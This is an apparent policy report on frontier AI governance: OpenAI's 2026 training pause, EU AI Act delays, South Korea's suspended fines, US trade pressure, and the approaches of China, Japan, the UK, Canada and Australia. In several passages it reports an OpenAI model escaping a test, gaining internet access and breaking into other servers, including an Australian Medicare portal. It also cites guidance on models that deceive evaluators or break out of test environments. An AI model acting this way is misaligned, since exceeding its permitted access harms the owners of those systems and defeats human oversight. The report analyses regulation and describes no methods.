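According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that year, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's critics had said companies would no longer do this, and no law or regulator required it. Eleven days without training is expensive for a company competing with other developers, so the pause is better evidence of commitment than a published policy.

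OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than it looks, because the company was under heavy pressure at the time. The European Commission had begun to question developers in August, the FTC was about to confirm an investigation, and OpenAI had just told Australia about the Medicare portal. OpenAI also decided itself when it was safe to resume. Still, the pause weakens the argument that no developer can stop alone, since OpenAI did so, at least for a short time and to fix a specific fault. An open-ended halt at a red line would require a far greater sacrifice, and no leading company has yet made one.

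### Why some companies do more than others

Company size explains little about how well companies kept their commitments, although large companies can afford more safety staff. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, came last in the White House study. IBM and Samsung published only partial documents after Seoul, while the start-up Magic published a policy on time.

Home country seems to matter more. Nine of the eleven American signatories at Seoul have published a policy, and none of the three Chinese signatories has. Chinese developers must follow binding rules at home and may see little use in a document written for foreign readers. However, the incident rules the index cites deal mainly with unlawful content, not catastrophic risks. The pattern does not hold outside these two countries. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each have one signatory with a full policy and one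 without.

Exposure to EU law does not predict how the companies rank either. Mistral is based in France and signed the EU's Code of Practice, yet it has published no policy and came last in the index. Meta refused to sign the code and rose from sixth place to fourth. This is a rough test, because almost all the leading developers sell in Europe and so differ little in their exposure.

Customer demand helps explain which promises companies keep, but it is less useful for explaining why some companies keep more of them than others. All sixteen firms in the White House study described what their models can do, but eleven gave no evidence of protecting model weights, which buyers rarely ask about. Results were similarly split under Responsible Care, where members' plants had fewer accidents but polluted no less.

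Pressure from staff is the hardest kind to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in the index with a published whistleblowing policy, and they rank first and second, but the grade is partly based on having such a policy. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the statement against building superintelligence, and all three companies weakened their pause pledges anyway. Z.ai's chief executive also signed the statement, but the company still has no safety policy.

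Companies' scores on the White House commitments correlate most closely with membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the rest. All six were also among the first seven companies to sign, so early commitment could explain the gap instead. The seventh, Inflection AI, never joined the forum and scored 37%, which suggests that signing early isn't the explanation, but it is only one company. The forum may also attract developers that already take safety seriously. The rubric gave members credit for sharing information through the forum, but that was one of 30 indicators and can't account for a gap of over 30 points.

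None of these explanations accounts for the gap between 3 days and 29, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, belong to the same forum, signed the same EU code and compete for many of the same customers. The gap is consistent with a difference in their procedures. Anthropic had a written process for escalating serious incidents and reporting them to authorities, which it had drawn up to comply with Californian and EU law, while OpenAI had reported to the index that it had no written duty to notify anyone.

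## When penalties are postponed again

Legal duties can shape what a company prepares, as they did with Anthropic's incident procedure, but they are less likely to do so if the company expects the government to postpone them. The *credibility* of a date in law is how strongly companies expect the authority to gain its power to punish on that date and then use it. A date can lose credibility if legislators move it, or if the authority does nothing after it arrives.

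### Telling a delay from an abandonment

In a planned delay, the law sets the start date for penalties from the outset, as the AI Act did for GPAI providers. In a repeated delay, the government postpones a date it had already announced. In a quiet abandonment, the duty stays in law, but nobody enforces it and no official announces the change. Early on, abandonment looks the same as a regulator's patience, so an observer needs signs that appear before the penalty is due.

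- **A fixed date.** Legislators have to vote in public to change a date in a statute, while a ministry can extend a suspension of "at least a year" by doing nothing.
- **A funded regulator.** A government that means to enforce a law has to hire people first, which costs money.
- **Published guidance.** Once companies can find out what a duty requires, the most respectable reason for another delay is gone.
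- **Early requests for information.** A regulator that asks questions is using scarce staff on the law and will have to do something with the answers.

A fixed date costs a government the least to announce, so it should carry the least weight of the four.

### The EU moves one date and keeps another

The AI Act's high-risk rules cover AI used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. They regulate finished systems, so they have little bearing on frontier models, but they show how firmly the EU keeps its deadlines. The rules for sensitive uses were due on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission gained its power to fine GPAI providers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in products by a year, to 2 August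 2028.

Companies had asked for more than this. In July 2025 over forty European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause covering both the GPAI duties and the high-risk rules. Thomas Regnier, the Commission spokesman, replied that there would be no pause. In November the Commission itself proposed delaying the high-risk rules, though not the GPAI duties, so companies that had still expected a delay after his answer were partly right.

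The official reason for the delay is that preparations were behind schedule. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that providers would use to show that their systems comply. Many member states had not set up the authorities to supervise those providers, or the system for assessing products. According to the regulation's preamble, keeping the old date would have added costs that the benefits did not justify.

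The Commission first proposed start dates that depended on when companies had guidance to follow. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules for sensitive uses would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were available, and no later than December 2027. The rules for products would have begun twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than August 2028. The final law makes those latest dates the actual start dates, which ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* (2026) describes as fixed with "no ifs or buts". Companies can now plan around a known date, but they are no longer guaranteed six months to prepare. For example, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale. If it publishes on that day, providers would have three months before the December start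 date.

In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities objected to the delay. They were concerned about postponing the Act's core protections and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties.

Another problem with the omnibus is that it exempts more products from the rules. A provider that has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules begin can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market unaltered for years. By moving the date, the EU added 16 months of new products to this exempt group and gave companies a reason to release products just before the deadline. The exemption is worth less for software that changes often, as most AI products do.

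The duties behind the GPAI date had applied since August 2025, which may help explain why that date held. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes that the omnibus does not defer obligations already in effect. GPAI providers had also had the Code of Practice for a year, and they answer to a single AI Office that already existed, whereas the high-risk rules had neither finished standards nor a full set of national authorities. This difference fits the official explanation well. Politics may also have helped, since the high-risk rules affect many ordinary European businesses and the GPAI rules affect only a few model developers. The omnibus also tightens the Act by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

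The EU published the omnibus on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls this the very last minute. Parliament and the member states had agreed on the substance months earlier, so well-advised companies had probably stopped preparing for the August deadline before the omnibus was published, but companies that went only by the law in force had to keep preparing.

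### South Korea keeps the duties and suspends the fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content, manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and transport, and meet safety requirements for the most powerful models. The safety requirements are the part closest to the Seoul commitments, but according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the government believed in January that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the threshold for them.

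Businesses had asked for a moratorium on the duties themselves. *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the government refused and offered a grace period for fines instead. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which is in charge of the act, promised at least a year, and officials have said they may extend it depending on international standards and market conditions. IAPP's opinion article *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the suspension "multi-year", which is longer than the ministry has committed to.

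During the suspension the ministry will not normally investigate companies either, except in cases of deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. A company that only mislabels a video is therefore unlikely to be investigated this year.

Even without the suspension, the fines would be small, with a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,300). Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a local representative for a large foreign company, and disobeying an order to correct a breach. (The Korea Herald mentions only the last.) If a company thought it had a 0.3 chance of being caught, as in the earlier model of expected penalties, even the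 maximum fine, certain to arrive on time, would cost it about $6,000 on average. Few companies would redesign a product to avoid that, so the Korean case is weak evidence about whether delayed fines work. It is better evidence of how companies respond to a legal duty when the fine for breaching it is very small.

By September the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about the transparency duties (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). The queries suggest that many companies intended to comply, but they also show that eight months of guidance had not settled what companies must label or which systems count as high-impact. Nobody has published a count of how many companies label their content.

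Only about ten companies have asked the ministry for a formal ruling on whether their system is high-impact, according to Seoul Shinmun (2026). Companies may be avoiding an answer they might not like, or few may need a ruling, since the government said in January that no domestic service was high-impact.

In their latest statements, officials gave no date for the first fines. On 17 September a ministry official told Seoul Shinmun that the ministry was aiming to revise its high-impact guidelines by January 2027 and would publish them by the middle of that year at the latest. On 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided that future AI rules should mostly be made by amending the Basic Act or other existing laws, according to OhmyNews (2026). The promised year of suspension ends on 22 January 2027. If the guidelines are not published until June, the ministry will have to either start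 fining companies before it has clarified the rules or extend the suspension.

The signs look quite different in the three cases.

| Sign | EU fines for GPAI providers | EU high-risk rules | South Korea's fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Yes, and the EU kept it | Yes, after one postponement | No, only a minimum of one year |
| Funded regulator | AI Office in place, though short of staff | Depends on each member state | Ministry in place, with a support desk |
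| Published guidance | Code of Practice a year before the fines | Standards unfinished, some guidance due in 2027 | Published, but under revision |
| Early requests for information | A year of talks, the first formal requests in late August 2026, and questions about the break-ins in the autumn | None yet, as the duties have not begun | Investigations suspended, with exceptions |

In late 2025, the guidance and the regulator would have helped predict which EU date would hold, while the first row would not, because both sets of rules had the same fixed date. For the high-risk rules, the signs from guidance and the regulator are still weak. The European Commission said just before August 2026 that enforcement would depend on member states giving their authorities enough resources. If the standards are still missing in June 2027, six months before the new date, another postponement becomes quite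 likely.

South Korea's suspension does not look like an abandonment so far, since the ministry is still answering questions and revising its guidelines. But it could become one more easily than the EU's postponement could, because the suspension can continue without a vote. The ministry has also tied an extension to international standards, so it could cite the EU's postponement to justify one.

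### American pressure on European penalties

A foreign government cannot change a date in EU law, but it can retaliate against the use of a penalty. The United States has several ways to do this, and so far it has aimed them mostly at laws other than the AI Act.

The main one is Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows tariffs and other measures against unfair foreign trade practices after an investigation. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, proposes using it against the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. After the Commission fined Google under that law in July 2026, President Trump announced that a Section 301 investigation would begin "immediately". He also promised that the EU's fines on American technology companies "will be entirely reversed",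 CBS News reported in *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

In August the US Trade Representative's office had not yet opened the investigation but planned to do so soon, according to a Politico report that the Ukrainian site iPress summarised. On 28 November an opinion column, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging the president to start it formally. On 25 November the office had proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods, but National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains that these rest on a finding of excess manufacturing capacity. They have no stated connection to technology rules. The office kept a 20% rate in reserve in case talks or existing commitments prove unsatisfactory, and it could use that rate as leverage in other disputes.

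In September the US Justice Department also applied to support X's court challenge to a €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists Mistral AI among the European companies that the US Trade Representative's office named as possible targets of fees or restrictions in the United States over the EU's digital rules.

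The documented effects on enforcement are small. The Commission fined Google despite months of American complaints, and it says it will defend the X fine. It has been talking to Washington about the Digital Markets Act since at least April. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, told Politico that the strategy was to gain time through dialogue while avoiding anything that looked legally binding.

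American pressure was probably not the main reason for the delay to the high-risk rules. Most of the leading GPAI providers are American, so if Washington had been the main influence, the EU would have been expected to move the GPAI date first. Instead, it kept that date and moved the one that mattered more to European manufacturers and employers. The omnibus doesn't mention American pressure either, but that is weaker evidence, because legislators would be unlikely to acknowledge it in a preamble. American pressure may still have added to the case for delay that European companies were already making.

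The planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic will be a harder test, and Bloomberg has reported that they could increase tensions with the United States. A delay of a few weeks in opening them would not show that the Commission had given in, but dropping the cases soon after a trade concession, without publishing its reasons, would be stronger evidence.

Threats can also weaken a penalty even if the EU changes nothing, because a company has less reason to avoid a fine it thinks its government may get reversed. Mason notes in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that Trump has carried out some of his tariff threats and retreated from others. After its fine, Google said it appreciated the American government's engagement.

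### Does delay teach companies to wait?

Critics of postponement say each delay rewards the companies that prepared least. Suppose two firms sell hiring software, and complying with the high-risk rules costs each of them €50,000 a month. One was ready on 2 August 2026. The other guessed the date would move and did nothing, which will save it €800,000 over the 16 months to December 2027. The first firm will probably start later next time. If many firms do the same, few will be ready in late 2027, and that will become an argument for the next delay.

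The EU case supports this argument. The Commission ruled out a pause, then proposed one four months later, and its treatment of older products also rewards waiting. South Korea is a milder case. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Basic Act in about six weeks last summer. One would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty. A company that would benefit has good reason to wait and see whether the bill passes before building a labelling system.

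Defenders of postponement reply that enforcing an unclear duty achieves little. Companies produce documents that look compliant because nobody can tell them what compliance requires, and a regulator that fines them may lose in court. Frederico Costa, who heads AI policy for Asia and the Pacific at Amazon Web Services, praised South Korea for spending its first year on guidance, saying that duties work best when standards and guidance already exist (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*). His company gains from light enforcement, but the queries sent to the support desk do show that companies are confused. The GDPR also supports his argument, since the EU kept its start date although many regulators were not ready, and a rush of rewritten privacy policies followed.

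The prediction about lost court cases has less evidence behind it, since neither the EU nor South Korea has yet lost a case over an unclear AI duty. But the X case shows how hard a company will fight even a modest fine that followed a two-year investigation, so a regulator without settled standards would run a real risk of losing.

Both arguments are sound for some duties, and the two governments could have treated those duties separately. A provider cannot easily prove that a medical AI system is accurate enough when no standard defines "enough", so the EU had good grounds to postpone that duty. It had weaker grounds to postpone all the high-risk requirements, including simpler ones such as keeping logs. South Korea avoided that mistake by leaving its duties in force, but it suspended the fines for clear and unclear duties alike. A large foreign company knows whether it has appointed a local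 representative, so the unfinished guidelines on high-impact AI would not justify the ministry extending the suspension for that duty in January.

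## Why governments that signed the same texts act differently

Unlike the EU and South Korea, which have fines they can postpone, the five governments below had no law in force in early December 2026 that penalised developers for mishandling the risks of frontier models. All five had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The table shows which of three later texts each one signed: the Seoul Declaration, the Call for Control and the Paris Call.

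| | Later texts signed | Law on frontier models | Penalties | Testing body | Next dated step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | None of the three | None; binding rules cover AI services for the public | For breaking the service rules, not for ignoring guidance on frontier risks | No single one; the China AI Safety and Development Association is the nearest counterpart | No date for the promised AI law |
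| Japan | Seoul, Paris Call | A 2025 law that allows only guidance and advice | None; planned for companies that disobey orders | Japan AI Safety Institute | Bill planned for parliament's 2027 ordinary session |
| United Kingdom | Seoul, Paris Call | None | None | AI Security Institute | G20 summit in Manchester, 27–28 November 2027 |
| Canada | All three | None | None | Canadian AI Safety Institute | None for frontier models |
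| Australia | Seoul, Call for Control | None; mandatory standards announced in November 2026 | "Significant penalties" promised, no amount given | Australian AI Safety Institute | No date for the bill |

Japan's place on the Paris list is disputed. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi did not sign. The table includes Japan because the official Dutch list and Global News both do.

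Signing these texts does not reliably predict a government's domestic policy. Canada signed all of them but plans no law on frontier models. Australia did not sign the Paris Call but announced binding duties for frontier developers the next day.

### China: guidance for frontier risks, law for public services

Chinese regulators mostly attach binding duties to the service a company offers rather than the model behind it. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the key question is whether a company provides generative AI to the public in mainland China. If it does, it may have to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. After launch, it must meet requirements on content, user protection and labelling. Officials can also inspect the service's training data and algorithms.

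The national standards committee TC260 covers the frontier risks in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. It lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it asks developers to check safety during training. The framework is only guidance, and Zhao points out that it gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to follow a model's training.

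Suppose an unreleased Chinese agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did. The framework describes that danger but doesn't bind the developer. The service rules are binding, but they wouldn't apply because the developer hasn't yet offered the model to the public, though ordinary laws against hacking would. The EU has much the same gap, if the companies' lawyers are right about testing. Zhao sees another weakness in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Publishing the weights may not count as providing a service, and the developer can't recall the copies.

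Guidance can be changed quickly. In discussing the framework's previous version, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how China's internet regulator kept its influence through yearly updates without rushing out new binding rules. But someone must be able to tell whether developers follow the guidance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted that avoiding heavy regulation makes good safety evaluations critical, and that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature in China, as elsewhere.

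Chinese officials now promise more binding law. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that a vice minister of justice announced work on comprehensive AI legislation. In October the Communist Party and the cabinet called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*.

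The most detailed statement came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that he promised faster legislation and safety standards covering models from development to operation. He also said developers must be open about safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If the standards turn out to be binding, they could close the gap before release. Wang also promised transition periods to ease the burden on companies, so China has announced a deferral of duties it has not yet published.

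### Japan: a law without fines, and its revision

Japan's AI law, fully in force since September 2025, allows the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance, advice and information. Companies that use AI in their business are also asked to cooperate with public policy. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) confirms that neither provision carries a penalty. Since "information" can include telling the public, a company that ignores the advice mainly risks bad publicity.

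The law's drafters chose this deliberately. In May 2024 the government's AI strategy team argued in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* that a joint public-private body might supervise the largest developers better than a ministry, because the technology changes fast and varies widely. That December an expert panel warned that excessive regulation could hold back innovation. The panel wanted legal rules only where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024).

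By that principle, a purely voluntary system is justified only if companies cooperate, and the government now believes some have not. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) reports that companies can currently choose whether to answer official inquiries and that, according to a new draft, some did not cooperate. When a working group met in October to review the law, members also questioned whether officials could ask for a report before any harm had occurred.

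Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reported that the Japanese government presented the outline of an amendment on 27 November, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Providers of the most capable services would have to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and report serious harm or a concrete risk of it to the government. The rules would cover foreign companies with users in Japan.

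The government would first recommend a correction, then order one if the company ignored the recommendation without good reason. It could punish the company only for disobeying the order or refusing to provide a report. Infobae, citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $627,000), but the official outline sets no amount.

This works much like a right to cure and is just as poorly suited to break-ins. It suits the problem Japan has documented, companies not answering questions, but a fine of that size would matter little to a leading developer.

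### The United Kingdom: the strongest institute and no bill

Three years after hosting the Bletchley summit, the UK still has no law on frontier models. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". According to *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026), an opinion column in Computer Weekly, a draft bill was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024 and a consultation was expected in late 2025, but neither had appeared by March 2026. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports no movement under him either.

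A bill in Parliament from Alex Sobel, a backbencher, would ban artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the authorities. The definition, set out in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), depends on what a system can do rather than how much computing power went into it. That fits the danger better than a computing threshold does, but developers might not know whether the ban covers a model until they have built it. The government does not back the bill, and such bills rarely pass.

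The government's own plans are more modest. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and said "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. The reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential services, in which case a hospital would have to report a break-in by an AI model but the model's developer would not.

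Burnham took up AI risk himself on 30 November, after officials at the AI Security Institute wrote to him and a cyberattack hit the benefits ministry. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quotes a commentator who says those two events changed his mind. Burnham told MPs that he wanted human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on how companies manage those risks, and benefits for the public. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

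Burnham hopes countries will agree on these safeguards in a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The compact would be another international text, and unless Britain also passes a law, developers in the UK could be as free in a year's time as they are now.

### Canada and Australia: similar starts, different results

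Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of a larger bill, which died in 2025 (Mondaq, *Finding The Balance*, 2026). The national strategy of June 2026, "AI for All", does not revive the act. Mondaq's *A Framework Without A Rulebook* concludes that the government is not currently considering a comprehensive AI law and prefers targeted rules on matters such as privacy and online harms.

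Three months after publishing that strategy, Canada signed the Call for Control, in which leaders asked for mandatory testing before release. No Canadian law requires such testing. When asked that week whether Canada was leading on AI safety, AI minister Evan Solomon mentioned planned rules on chatbots and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). Solomon has also promised a digital regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*). The regulator could matter for chatbots, but it won't help with frontier models unless parliament imposes duties on their developers that the regulator can enforce.

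At the end of 2025, Australia also shelved the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI that it had proposed in 2024, in favour of existing laws. The government changed course after an OpenAI model entered a Medicare statistics portal. On 10 November 2026 it announced that frontier developers would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety policies and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties.

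Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not set a start date or said which models will be covered, beyond describing them as the most sophisticated models at the "cutting edge" of current capability. A court could not apply that description without knowing who decides which models meet it.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case, including one to consider changes to criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company would commit a crime if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone at the company intended the harm, but they would have to show what steps were reasonable, which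 is hard while the technical standards are unsettled.

A parliamentary committee has since proposed a protection to encourage companies to report more openly. Regulators could not use certain mandatory reports of possible unauthorised activity to penalise the company that made them, but they could still investigate independently and penalise the company using other evidence. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes this and the committee's other recommendations, none of which is law yet. The protection would make it less risky for a company to report quickly, but it could also make a case harder to win, since investigators would have to show that their evidence did not come from the report.

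### What the testing institutes can do

A safety institute can test a model and advise a government, but it can't force a developer to change anything unless a law gives someone that power. Britain has no such law, but it put £100 million into its institute's predecessor in 2023, and the institute has tested leading American models before release. The institute is also expected to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

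That access depends on the companies and on the US government. The Trump administration blocked foreign testing bodies from accessing American frontier models for a time in 2026. In October Narayan announced that testing had resumed, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British statute could have required companies to grant access as a condition of selling in the UK. It could not have overridden an American ban, but it would have given the companies a reason to lobby Washington for an exception.

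The other institutes are smaller or have less to do with enforcement. Canada launched its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It has now promised three times as much to LawZero, Bengio's organisation, which develops safer AI and does not inspect other developers. In July 2026 the Japanese cabinet decided to expand Japan's institute substantially (Jiji Press, *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*), and the institute might carry out technical investigations under the November outline. China has an association that some of its leading AI experts built (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

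Australia's plan would connect testing to penalties. Its institute, part of the industry department, would assess models, and the new regulator would enforce the rules. The parliamentary committee wants the institute to get more money and evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside the laboratories. It suggests relying on the network of national institutes for models trained abroad, so Australian rules could depend on tests that British or American officials carry out under looser arrangements.

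### Four explanations for the divergence

A government with domestic AI developers has a reason to spare them costs. Canada seems to fit this pattern. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) reports that Canada's budget of 5 November includes an investment of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere. Four days later, both Cohere and the government signed a declaration without sanctions. Australia and Japan fit as well, since their new rules largely target foreign companies.

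China doesn't fit the explanation that governments avoid binding rules to protect their AI companies, since it has far more leading developers than the other four countries and also more binding rules. Even if those rules mostly leave frontier risks alone, protecting companies can't explain why Chinese officials now want standards for development too. Canada is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it could pass a law and still protect Cohere by setting a threshold that only the largest American developers reach.

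Fear of losing investment is a better explanation for caution in general. Japan's experts worried openly about innovation, and Canada has more than 200 data centre projects in the pipeline. But Australia also wants data centres, including a huge one near Sydney that involves OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), and its government still announced penalties. It may have judged the risk small, since the duties would apply to companies operating in Australia and a developer could not avoid them just by building its data centre elsewhere. A developer could refuse to offer its best models there, but it would lose customers. The fear explains details of design, such as Wang's transition periods, better than it explains whether a law exists at all.

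Legal traditions explain the form of a government's AI rules better than they explain whether those rules are binding. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, published by Mondaq, describes how China regulated social media, games and online shopping sector by sector and is doing the same with AI, leaving a general law for later. Japan's outline likewise uses other Japanese digital laws as the reference for its penalties. But the UK, Canada and Australia have closely related legal systems and parliaments, and one has announced binding duties, one has promised a bill for over two years and one has decided against a general law. Tradition also changes slowly, so it probably doesn't explain why Japan began revising its voluntary approach barely a year after its law took full effect.

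The UK has the most testing experience of the five governments but no bill, which is the clearest evidence that a lack of technical staff is not what holds governments back. Australia has the opposite problem. When its government announced a regulator, Prins Ralston, the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the qualified people were in the plan. Technical capacity may even reduce the pressure for a law. While the British institute had voluntary access to new models, ministers could say that the system worked. A shortage of experts will matter more once laws are in force, as it already does at the EU's AI Office.

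None of the four explains why three of these governments changed direction in the autumn of 2026. Events at home explain it better. Australia acted after a model entered one of its government's websites, and Burnham acted after an attack on a British ministry. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) also traces the Australian review to the hacking. Canada's leaders read about the same incidents abroad and proposed no duties for frontier developers. The pattern rests on a handful of cases, and Japan fits it only loosely, since its government was responding to a general rise in AI-assisted attacks and to companies that did not cooperate. Nor does an incident determine the response, since Australia planned a regulator while Britain planned a summit declaration.

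### Where implementation has stalled

A promise can stall because no agency is responsible for it, nobody has defined which models it covers, there is no money to enforce it, or parliament never gets to vote on it. A country can face several of these obstacles at once, so the table lists the one that currently matters most in each country.

| Obstacle | Country | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No responsible agency | Canada | A body with duties to enforce against frontier developers; current plans concern privacy and online harms |
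| No responsible agency | Australia | The regulator, which the government has announced but parliament has not created |
| No definition of a covered model | China | A legal trigger based on a model's capabilities, as the existing one is a service to the public |
| No definition of a covered model | Japan | Figures for the two proposed criteria, capability and number of users in Japan |
| No parliamentary time | United Kingdom | A government bill on frontier developers |

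Japan's obstacle is probably the easiest to remove. The working group has already compared the computing thresholds in EU and American state law. Its members warned, though, that developers will need less computing power over time and that the law should also take capabilities into account. China would have to change more, because its regulators would need authority over models the public has never used.

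Parliamentary time is partly a matter of choice, since a British government with a majority largely decides what the House of Commons debates. Burnham could add duties for developers to the cyber bill already before the House of Lords, without waiting for a separate AI bill or the Manchester summit.

The table lists no country as held back by lack of money, because other obstacles come first. Money is likely to be Australia's next obstacle. Once parliament creates the regulator, the government will have to pay for staff who can assess frontier models, and it will compete for them with the companies it wants to regulate.

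## Enforcement between states

None of the AI frameworks since Bletchley lets one state penalise another for failing to carry it out. The EU can fine OpenAI, and Australia may soon be able to, but neither can penalise Canada for leaving tests voluntary at home after signing the Call for Control. Fines on companies are no substitute, because each government decides whether to impose them. A state that spares its developers the cost of safety may give them an advantage over foreign rivals, while the harm can fall on another country, as it did when an American company's model entered an Australian government website. Washington has threatened trade penalties over technology rules, but so far these would punish the EU for enforcing its laws rather than for failing to enforce them.

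### A binding treaty without a penalty

A binding treaty would not necessarily change this. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted one in 2024, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Its parties must keep the development and use of AI consistent with the three principles in its title. They must also have measures to identify and reduce risks and, "where appropriate", require tests before a system is first used.

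The convention is not yet in force. A signature shows support, but a state becomes fully bound only when it ratifies, which often requires a vote in parliament. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The convention takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. Even if four more signatories ratified in December, it would not enter into force until 1 April 2027. No EU country has signed separately, so the three member-state ratifications would probably have to come from non-EU members such as Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

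Once in force, the convention will bind governments more tightly than developers. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party can either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will rely on its AI Act. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions of this kind to limit the convention's effectiveness.

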